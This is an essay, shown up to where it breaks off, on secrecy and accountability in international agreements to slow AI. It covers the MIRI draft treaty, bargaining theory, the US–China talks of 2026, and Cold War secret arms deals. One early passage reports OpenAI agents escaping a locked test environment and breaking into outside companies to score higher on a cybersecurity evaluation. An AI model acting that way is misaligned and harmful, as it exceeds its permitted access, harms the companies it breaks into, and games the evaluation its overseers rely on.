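# Secrecy and public accountability in international agreements to slow dangerous AI

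## What an AI restraint agreement contains and which parts could be secret

A restraint agreement is an arrangement between states, binding or not, to slow, limit or pause some part of AI development. Researchers have drafted versions of one, and in 2026 many employees of AI companies asked governments to lay the groundwork, but the effort is still at a very early stage. Governments negotiating an agreement would have to settle what developers may build, how each side checks the other, and who may see which information. Some of that information would help a spy or a military planner, and some would move share prices. Citizens and legislators might see only part of how the limits they live under work. Arms negotiators and central bankers have dealt with versions of this problem for decades.

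A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Drafters often base legal limits on training compute because they can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

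### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026). The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

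Their main worry was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, especially if those systems pursue goals their developers never intended. The worry became less abstract a week before the letter, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

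The experts Nolan consulted said that AI companies don't slow down, even though many insiders are worried, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. They said a company needs an outside party to confirm that the others are slowing down too, under the same rules. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would prefer that everyone hold back but does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.

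States are in much the same position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. The paper describes the trap a little differently, though. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at all mental tasks, would destroy whoever built it along with everyone else, so no one would gain by cheating. A government may still race if it suspects that its rival has not understood this. On either account, each side's willingness to stop depends heavily on what it can find out about the other.

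### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. Their November 2025 draft is a full treaty text in fifteen articles, with commentary. It goes far beyond anything in the July letter, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. It is a useful example because it specifies who reports what to whom.

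The parties would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the plans in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The parties would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the ban would allow. People could keep using those models. The parties would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers do more with the same compute.

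Counting calculations from outside is hard, so the drafters would track the hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The limit is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the agreement's thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster could cross the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, but would take two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

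Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and hand over a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would collect the registers and coordinate the monitoring. The agreement is meant to attract nearly all other states by letting members keep their AI chips under supervision and preventing outsiders from buying any.

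Proposals also differ on how the limits should end. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke chose that period so that members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to build.

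### What the draft keeps confidential

The text contains confidentiality clauses throughout. Developers would show their training code and data to the technical body's staff only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors could not take data out of the building. Facilities that matter for national security, such as military data centres, might admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated checks. After a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, the inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The technical body would also test new models, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the details of those tests as "secret by default". The body's director could release these details to member states or the public if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

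Most of this secrecy would not apply to the United States and China. The technical body would have to give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance. The drafters reason that neither power would trust a check it could not repeat, which seems right. But they leave unresolved a conflict between this rule and another paragraph of the same article. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden cluster, the technical body would have to protect the engineer's identity and also pass what it had learned to Beijing.

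### Five parts and five audiences

Governments could decide separately whether to keep each of five parts of a restraint agreement secret: the talks, the agreement's existence, its terms, the monitoring data and the findings about breaches.

The content of talks is the easiest part to keep secret. The public may know that delegations are meeting, as in the US–China talks of 2026, without knowing what they offer each other. The MIRI paper sketches a path to its treaty in which the two governments would exchange confidential disclosures every year, well before any binding limit. The disclosures would cover the purpose and capabilities of each side's most consequential AI systems and the locations of its data centres, but not the models' weights or algorithms.

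Hiding the existence of an agreement is harder, partly because the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties. The MIRI draft could not work in secret because it depends on new laws with penalties, on private owners declaring their chips, and on almost every country joining. A narrow pledge between two leaders would need much less of this and leave less evidence.

Besides publishing everything or hiding the whole agreement, the parties can make an agreement public and keep some of its terms secret. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals. It included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of declared weapons. Any term that binds companies has to reach them, however, because a researcher cannot avoid a forbidden method without knowing that it is forbidden.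 Publishing terms can also cause problems. Finke expects companies to work towards meeting whatever condition would lift the limits, regardless of what the condition was meant to achieve, and to use a known expiry date to prepare for a burst of development. Finke does not suggest hiding the condition or the date, but it is hard to see how companies could plan around a date they did not know.

Monitoring data is what inspectors, sensors and declarations reveal about a party's facilities and activities. The case for secrecy looks strongest for this data. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows states, as a last resort, to attack data centres being used to develop superintelligence, so a register of chip locations under such a treaty also serves as a list of targets.

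Secrecy about breaches, however, could weaken punishment. Finke assumes a scenario in which no state can switch off another's chips and states comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. That damage occurs only among those who learn of the violation. Under the MIRI draft, disputes could go to closed technical sessions, and a formal finding would need consensus in the Executive Council, so as drafted the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The other side's evidence might then never leave its intelligence agencies. A state must make a public statement only when it takes coercive action such as sabotage or an air strike. It must then explain its purpose, name its targets and state the conditions for stopping, at the outset or as soon as security permits.

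Each part of an agreement may be kept secret from a different group: the rival parties, the states outside the agreement, the legislatures that must pass laws and budgets to carry it out, the companies it binds or the general public. A foreign rival may have access to information that the home public lacks. Under the MIRI draft, the chip register would go to the technical body and then to the American and Chinese governments, but no article requires anyone to publish it. A Chinese official could therefore look up the chips in an American data centre without the people living next to it being able to do the same.

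By contrast, the draft would give each country's own authorities complete records of chip sales, while foreign inspectors might check only limited samples. American officials and the American companies that sold the chips would therefore know things that a Chinese inspector did not. Congress could also ask to see the records, but nothing in the draft would make them public.

### Deep and shallow secrets

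Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know that they exist. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) applied to governments a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private dealings such as contracts. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists but not what it contains, while a deep secret is one they do not know exists. People can contest a shallow secret by demanding its release, guessing at its content or voting against those who keep it, but with a deep secret they do not know that there is anything to ask about.

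Pozen sees a continuum between the two extremes, and he measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sort of people can matter as much as the number. In his example, a few CIA officers are planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers hear of the plot, only a few more people know, but the lawyers have a different job and may well try to stop it. Timing matters because people who learn of a policy only after officials have carried it out can no longer influence it. A programme that the executive discloses to the other branches of government, but not to the public, falls somewhere in the middle.

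By these measures, the chip register in the MIRI draft is a shallow secret. Anyone who read the treaty would know that the register exists, what it contains and who holds it, and could find many of the larger sites on satellite images. A private promise between two presidents to exempt one military laboratory would be a deep secret. Exceptions to the draft's training limits are harder to classify. The technical body may authorise them for activities it considers safe, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft does not require it to announce them. Readers of the treaty would know that exceptions were possible, but not whether the body had granted any.

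Pozen admits that whether an unannounced exception is deep or shallow depends on how broadly one describes the secret. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic bomb. His test is whether what people already know gives them meaningful notice of what officials are hiding. An exception for a cancer model would probably pass because the treaty text mentions medical technology, but an exception for a weapons laboratory would not.

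Pozen finds good arguments for state secrecy in general, such as keeping plans from adversaries and letting officials change their minds in private. He finds these arguments much harder to extend to deep secrets, which leave outsiders no chance to object or correct a mistake. This is a reason to prefer shallow secrets, but it does not settle which secrets a restraint agreement needs. Whether to keep the talks, the agreement's existence, its terms, the monitoring data or the findings about breaches secret depends in each case on what secrecy gains, what it loses, and whom the parties would be keeping the secret from.

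## How closed talks help governments reach an agreement

In January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". A year later he settled much of the Treaty of Versailles in private with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy. Most democracies now accept that governments should publish the treaties they sign, but few negotiators have ever accepted that the talks should be public too.

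The economists Fingleton and Raith (2001), in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, compared open-door negotiations, where the people a negotiator represents watch the whole process, with closed-door negotiations, where they see only the outcome. Closed talks can therefore end in a fully public agreement. The argument for closing them depends on how leaders behave when people at home are watching.

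### Why leaders posture in public

A leader who threatens another state in public and then backs down may be punished politically at home. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs, a term that also covers the penalty for openly breaking a promise. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. This makes public threats informative, because a leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to let the penalty grow. Fearon concluded that democracies, where the domestic audience is stronger, should back down less often and signal their intentions more clearly.

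The same costs can trap a leader. Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that in Fearon's model, a public threat can commit a leader to fight over something that was not worth a war at the start. If both leaders commit before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up at war.

Fearon wrote about crises, but much the same can happen in treaty talks. A president who has told voters that foreign inspectors will never enter an American data centre will find it hard to let them in later, even in return for something valuable.

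Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, models negotiations in which people do not know whether their negotiator shares their interests. Taking a hard line in public is an easy way to look loyal, so even a loyal negotiator who thinks a compromise would be better for everyone at home has a reason to refuse it. Behind closed doors, people cannot see a hard line, so they judge the negotiator by the result. Fingleton and Raith found a similar effect when people are unsure of the negotiator's skill rather than loyalty. In open talks, negotiators who are bad at reading the other side bargain more aggressively to pass for good ones.

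Stasavage concedes that openness makes it easier to hold officials accountable. A negotiator who really is disloyal can also act disloyally more easily in closed talks. Whether to close the talks therefore depends partly on how much people already trust the negotiators.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States could agree to relax some of its controls on chip exports if China limited its largest training runs. Chip controls are a realistic thing to trade, since *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser controls were among the main requests of China's president, Xi Jinping, at the Washington summit of September 2026. Suppose also that the deal gives the American president 2 arbitrary units of political benefit, and that each concession voters see the president make takes away 3.

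If the president has to offer the chips in public, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the president makes no offer and there is no deal. If only the Chinese negotiators hear the offer, the president loses nothing by making it and gains 2. A deal that needed two visible concessions would have to be worth more than 6 for the president to offer them in public.

This leaves out what happens when the talks end. Chip companies have to know the new rules, so voters will eventually learn of the concession. If the political damage is still 3 then, a president who thinks ahead will refuse to make the concession in private too. Closed talks with a public outcome help only if a concession does less political damage as part of a finished deal than as an opening offer.

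A concession should often do a president less political damage if voters first learn of it from the finished agreement, because they can see what their country got in return. A public offer is embarrassing even if China turns it down. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 to the president, and revealing the concession during the talks would do 3 in political damage. If waiting until the deal is finished reduces the damage to 1, the president comes out 1 ahead and signs. If the damage stays above 2, closed talks are not enough, and the president would have to keep the concession itself secret.

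### Giving way in private

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) used a model to show that a private threat can work as well as a fully credible public one. Fearon's argument seems to imply that private threats are useless, since a leader can drop one without anybody at home noticing. Kurizaki added the other leader's domestic audience to the model. That audience doesn't see its leader give in to a private threat, which makes giving in easier and can offset the threat's lower credibility. Kurizaki concedes that private threats convey less information, but they protect a leader who gives way to avoid an unnecessary war.

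Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border. Before a tribunal decided it in 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was prepared to enforce the American claim with troops. The British judge then voted with the three American members against the two Canadians. Britain could present the outcome to angry Canadians as a legal ruling, which would have been much harder if Roosevelt had made his threat in a speech.

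An American official could use the same method to tell Beijing that chip controls would tighten unless China accepted inspections. China could then accept them as its own contribution to safety. Beijing could also pressure Washington this way, and American voters might never find out why their government had changed its mind.

### What else closed doors hide

Snyder and Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much in practice, having found hardly any in crises since 1945. Leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They concede that audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, where the public was already hawkish. Fearon acknowledged in 1997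 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then back down, which his model does not predict.

If they are right, most of the 3 in the worked example comes from voters' disapproval of selling chips to China, and little from the embarrassment of backing down. Closed talks would then postpone much of the political damage until publication. But their evidence is about threats of force, and Stasavage's argument can hold even if that evidence is correct, because the negotiators he describes posture to look loyal whether or not they have threatened anyone.

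A more serious objection is that closed talks remove the political penalty for bad concessions as well as good ones. Suppose the president's gain of 2 comes from exempting a political ally's AI company, and the rest of the country loses 4. This deal should fail, and in public talks it would, by the same calculation as before, but in private talks it passes.

The losers may also be in other countries. Members of the World Trade Organization begin legal disputes with private consultations, which are meant to help them settle. In *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, Kucik and Pelc (2016) argue that this privacy also lets the two sides strike deals at the expense of other states, and they test this using product-level trade flows.

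An AI deal between Washington and Beijing would give third countries similar worries. In September 2026, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body of 29 countries that China launched in July. Such countries would have reason to fear a private bargain over who may buy chips.

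Private promises are also easier to break. Suppose the president would gain 1 by ignoring an American company's breach of the training limits. If the promise to enforce the limits is public and the president would lose 3 by breaking it, the president enforces them. If nobody at home knows about the promise, the president loses nothing by ignoring the breach. The obvious remedy is to publish the promise once the talks are over.

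Some promises may be credible even if they stay private. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader who secretly reassures an enemy despite strong opposition at home takes a political risk, because the enemy could reveal the contact and provoke a domestic backlash. Taking this risk is evidence of good intentions. It is an awkward foundation for an AI agreement because it works best for leaders whose publics would object most to what they are doing. It may also work unevenly, since an American president faces voters and a hostile press, while a Chinese leader has mainly the party elite to fear.

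The timing of disclosure matters even if the terms will eventually be public. According to Tufts University's account of a talk by the negotiation scholar Mikhail Troitskiy, early private meetings help build trust and widen the range of possible deals. If the secrecy lasts too long, however, the final terms can surprise people at home, and ratification may fail. Troitskiy was especially wary of half-secret talks, in which everyone knows that a mediator is at work but the mediator can't explain delays and so gets blamed for them. Such talks also give each side an incentive to leak information, whether true or false.

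### The back channel in the first strategic arms talks

A back channel is more secret than closed talks. Trusted envoys meet outside the official delegations, and most officials do not know they are meeting. The best-known example in arms control was between Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

The official delegations opened the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Helsinki in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the Americans. By the end of 1970 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on defences against ballistic missiles first. The United States wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

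Kissinger and Dobrynin took up the problem in January 1971. On 20 May, the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on limiting missile defences and also agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The Soviet Union had agreed to link the two, and the United States had accepted that the limits on offensive weapons would be less complete. A year later, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim freeze on offensive missiles.

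Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, learned of the May 1971 deal only shortly before the announcement. Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, seems to have known more. Earlier that month he had sounded Smith out on an idea that resembled what Kissinger and Dobrynin were discussing. Smith, who knew nothing of their channel, reported the idea to Washington as a new Soviet approach.

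Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the "Dirty Hand" Problem*, treats secret diplomacy as a choice between two evils, in which deception remains wrong even if it prevents something worse. Much of the deception in SALT I was aimed at Kissinger's own colleagues. The official talks had deadlocked even though they were closed to the public, so the back channel is weak evidence for Stasavage's argument about posturing in front of voters. A simpler explanation is that two men who spoke directly for their leaders could trade concessions without first getting several government departments to agree. Those departments were a sort of audience, though, and they could leak.

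Keeping the official negotiators out of the back channel caused problems. The May 1971 deal did not settle whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines. Kissinger had given Dobrynin the impression that the United States could accept either answer, but the American military could not accept leaving submarines out, because the Soviet Union was rapidly enlarging its submarine fleet. Smith's delegation spent months trying to bring submarines into the freeze, while the Soviet negotiators had good reason to think that Washington did not insist on it. In his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), Smith blamed the back channel for the confusion.

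Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972, and Brezhnev agreed to include submarines. The final protocol allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, and the United States 710 on 44. Critics objected that the Soviet ceiling would barely restrict what Moscow expected to build. At the May summit in Moscow, Nixon and Kissinger bargained over the remaining submarine terms while Smith and most of the American experts waited in Helsinki. The resulting text was unclear about some missiles on older Soviet submarines. Kissinger and Dobrynin resolved this with a clarification that became one of the agreement's secret terms.

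Leaders negotiating an AI agreement could make the same mistake in many ways. For example, two leaders could agree to freeze new frontier models without noticing that developers can make existing models much more capable through further training, which the MIRI draft caps separately. But the bargaining argument does not require leaders to exclude the engineers and lawyers who would notice such gaps, because a few dozen experts in a closed room are not a public audience.

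### Unofficial meetings in Geneva

In January 2024, the Financial Times revealed that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, organised the meetings. According to the newspaper, American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. The participants discussed the risks of AI and possible technical cooperation, and they planned to meet again. Large Chinese AI companies such as Baidu and Tencent did not take part.

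The participants preferred privacy for understandable reasons. The US government was tightening its chip controls that autumn, and an American company would not have wanted headlines about its meetings with Chinese state institutions. But nobody at the meetings could make a concession on behalf of a government. The meetings therefore show only that privacy can bring together people who would otherwise avoid being seen with each other, which is a much weaker claim than Stasavage's.

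The closed talks also brought AI companies into private discussions of rules that might one day bind them, with no legislators present. This did little harm while the participants were only exchanging views, but it would matter more if they began drafting rules. Roytburg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now favour a safety regime with extensive testing and verification, which a few well-funded companies could most easily satisfy.

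### The US–China talks of 2026

On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese government teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

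President Donald Trump, meanwhile, told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Yet Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy did not match its public position.

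This seems to fit the bargaining argument, since the leader was tough in public while his envoy made offers in private. But the offer didn't stay private for long. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for the incident line before the two leaders met. The White House then published the outcome within days of Trump's speech to the UN. If Trump expected the apparent change of position to do him serious political harm, he did little to hide it. An incident line is also a small concession, since it limits nobody's AI development. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

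Both governments published what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, in which both governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The texts differ in small ways, such as the date of the next exchange, which the White House promises "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

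The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue. The disagreement is trivial, but outsiders could spot it only because both texts were public.

The published texts leave out most of the details the channel needs to work. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The governments may have settled these points privately or not at all. If they agreed on a confidential list of incidents, officials would know when to use the channel. Without any list,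 they would have to decide during a crisis whether a runaway AI agent was worth reporting to a rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account is much weaker evidence than the September texts because it is one official's description of a conversation between two other people.

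Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target. By contrast, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the commitment in its written account of the meeting.

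Vague wording also weakens audience costs. Snyder and Borghard argue that the public can't hold a leader to a threat so vague that nobody can tell whether it has failed, and the same should apply to a promise. If an American drone attacked next year without a human decision, the administration could say the strike was not a "major" operation, and nobody could check that against an agreed text.

As far as is publicly known, closed talks have not yet produced a trade like the one in the worked example. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, which suggests that neither side gave up much to get it.

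Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to deal with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce. A written version of what they agreed in Shenzhen would take up little of the meeting, and it would let people in both countries see whether their leaders had promised the same thing.

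## Secret promises in past arms agreements

Governments that negotiate in secret usually intend to publish the agreement. But leaders have sometimes kept some of their promises secret, so legislators, allies and voters judged the agreement without knowing all its terms. The best-documented example is a promise that helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

### The American missiles in Turkey

In October 1962, American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return for a Soviet withdrawal. In his official reply, President John F. Kennedy offered only a pledge not to invade Cuba. But that evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell Dobrynin, already the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would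 also remove the Jupiters.

The National Security Archive at George Washington University has published a translation of Dobrynin's cable to Moscow about the meeting. Dobrynin wrote that Robert Kennedy said the president's greatest difficulty was discussing Turkey in public. NATO had formally approved the missile bases, Kennedy explained, and announcing their removal would "seriously tear apart NATO". He said the withdrawal would take four or five months. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later recalled that the officials who approved the message agreed to tell nobody else, and that the assurance would lapse if Moscow ever mentioned it.

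Khrushchev tried to get the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey in writing. In the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Peter Kornbluh describes how Robert Kennedy accepted a private letter from Khrushchev on 29 October and returned it the next day. Kennedy told Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the United States would keep its word, but that such a letter could do "irreparable harm" to his political career if it became public. Midterm elections were a week away, so secrecy protected the Kennedys politically as well as protecting NATO.

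According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only nine American officials knew of the deal, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. When Italy's prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, raised the possibility of a deal in January 1963, the president and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, denied there had been one.

They and their colleagues also misled Congress. On 25 January 1963, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, briefed senators in a closed session. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript, *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963), shows that Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether the missiles' removal was "in no way, shape or form" connected with the Cuban settlement. "That is correct, sir," Rusk replied. Senator George Aiken wondered why the United States had not got something for the missiles if they were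 leaving anyway. *U.S. Was Ready To Invade Cuba* (The Press, 1963) reported that McNamara told a House subcommittee that American military power was "the only reason" Khrushchev had given way.

Secrecy made the promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey harder to carry out. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the deal did not cover the Jupiters in Italy, but Washington removed them too, to draw less attention to the withdrawal from Turkey. American officials told both allies that they were modernising NATO's forces by replacing obsolete missiles with Polaris submarines. This explanation was true but left out the deal. Rusk had already raised the Jupiters' removal with Turkey in 1961. Turkey's generals still resisted until the United States promised more military aid.

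The officers who took down the Jupiter missiles did not know they were fulfilling a bargain with Moscow. Neither did John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation. McNamara had told him not to ask why he had the job. The State Department advised its embassies not to help photographers, but not to have them stopped either, because too much "mystery" would raise suspicions. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about six months after the promise. The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the "first arms reduction agreement" of the Cold War, because both sides dismantled working nuclear missiles.

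Outsiders had suspected a trade from the start. Italian leaders noticed that the Americans wanted to begin the withdrawal by 1 April, and Senator John Stennis was convinced there had been a deal. The first public hint from an insider came in 1969, in Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*. It mentioned his talk with Dobrynin about Turkey but denied any bargain. A year later, the former Turkish president İsmet İnönü told his parliament that Turkey had learned of the deal. Bundy described the private assurance in a book in 1988. In January 1989, at a conference in Moscow, Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen confirmed that the missiles had been part of the deal. He had cut a "very explicit" reference to this when he edited *Thirteen Days*.

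Both sides had carried out the agreement 26 years earlier, so disclosure could do it little harm by then, but the cover-up had already done other harm. In December 1962, a magazine article accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich" because he had proposed trading the missiles. The historian Gregg Herken concluded, from private letters and an interview with a co-author's son, that the president had pencilled in the phrase himself. The article also spread the story that Khrushchev had simply "blinked". Kornbluh argued in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) that this version misled scholars, policymakers and "even presidents" about how the two powers had avoided a nuclear war.

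### Israel's undeclared bomb

Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. The State Department had warned that Israel might already have a nuclear bomb. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2014) show that American officials had spent months debating whether to press Israel, perhaps by delaying delivery of Phantom jets. Kissinger thought the minimum American aim might be to keep Israel's possession of a bomb from becoming "an established international fact", according to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*.

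Historians have had to reconstruct what Nixon and Meir agreed from what their governments did next. In outline, Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2009) found that no single document describes the accord. Meir never disclosed what Nixon had told her. "I could not quote him then, and I will not quote him now," she said later, as Cohen and Burr (2006) recount.

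In February 1970, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Kissinger that in light of the conversation Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended annual American visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona. According to the History News Network, lower-level officials were not told and still thought in May that the visits might resume. In 1975, the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

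Avner Cohen described the understanding in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), and the US government released many of the supporting documents in 2006 and 2007. Disclosure changed very little. Most governments had long assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Israel still refused to confirm it. Adam Entous reported in the *New Yorker* in 2018 that every president from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump had signed a secret letter reassuring Israel that American arms control efforts would not threaten its arsenal.

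The understanding succeeded if its purpose was to keep Israel from openly declaring that it had a bomb. An open declaration might have pushed Arab governments to seek their own. But the understanding restrained Israel's weapons programme far less than its public statements, and it ended the visits American experts had used to try to monitor that programme.

### The 1974 dispute over submarine missiles

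SALT I came with two secret understandings from the Kissinger–Dobrynin back channel. In summer 1972, Kissinger and Dobrynin clarified that modern missiles on old diesel-powered submarines would count towards the Soviet limit. The protocol also let the United States increase its submarine missiles from 656 to 710 if it retired 54 older land-based ones, but Nixon privately assured Brezhnev that he had no plans to do so.

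Congress approved the agreement that autumn without knowing about either. In June 1974, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, charged that a secret understanding let the Soviet Union have 70 more submarine missiles than Congress had been told. Kissinger answered that the clarification had instead closed a loophole that would have allowed about 70 extra missiles. He seems to have been right about its effect, but he had to explain a document that Congress had never seen, and senators now wondered what else he had left out.

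The timing was bad because Nixon was about to leave for another summit in Moscow. That summit produced no agreement to replace the SALT I freeze, though the two sides were far apart for other reasons. Jackson had been hostile from the start. In May 1972, White House staff told Kissinger's party in Moscow that the "real problem" lay with him, according to a message preserved by the Office of the Historian. The secret terms made his existing opposition more persuasive at a time when the administration needed his support. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, senior officials saw Jackson as the key figure in winning the two-thirds of the Senate that the next treaty would require.

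### The suppliers' club in London

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following April, seven governments whose companies sold nuclear technology began to meet secretly in London. They included the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany. Each worried that if it refused to sell a sensitive plant, a competitor would take the order. France had not signed the NPT and did not want to be seen joining a cartel against developing countries, so it made confidentiality a condition of taking part.

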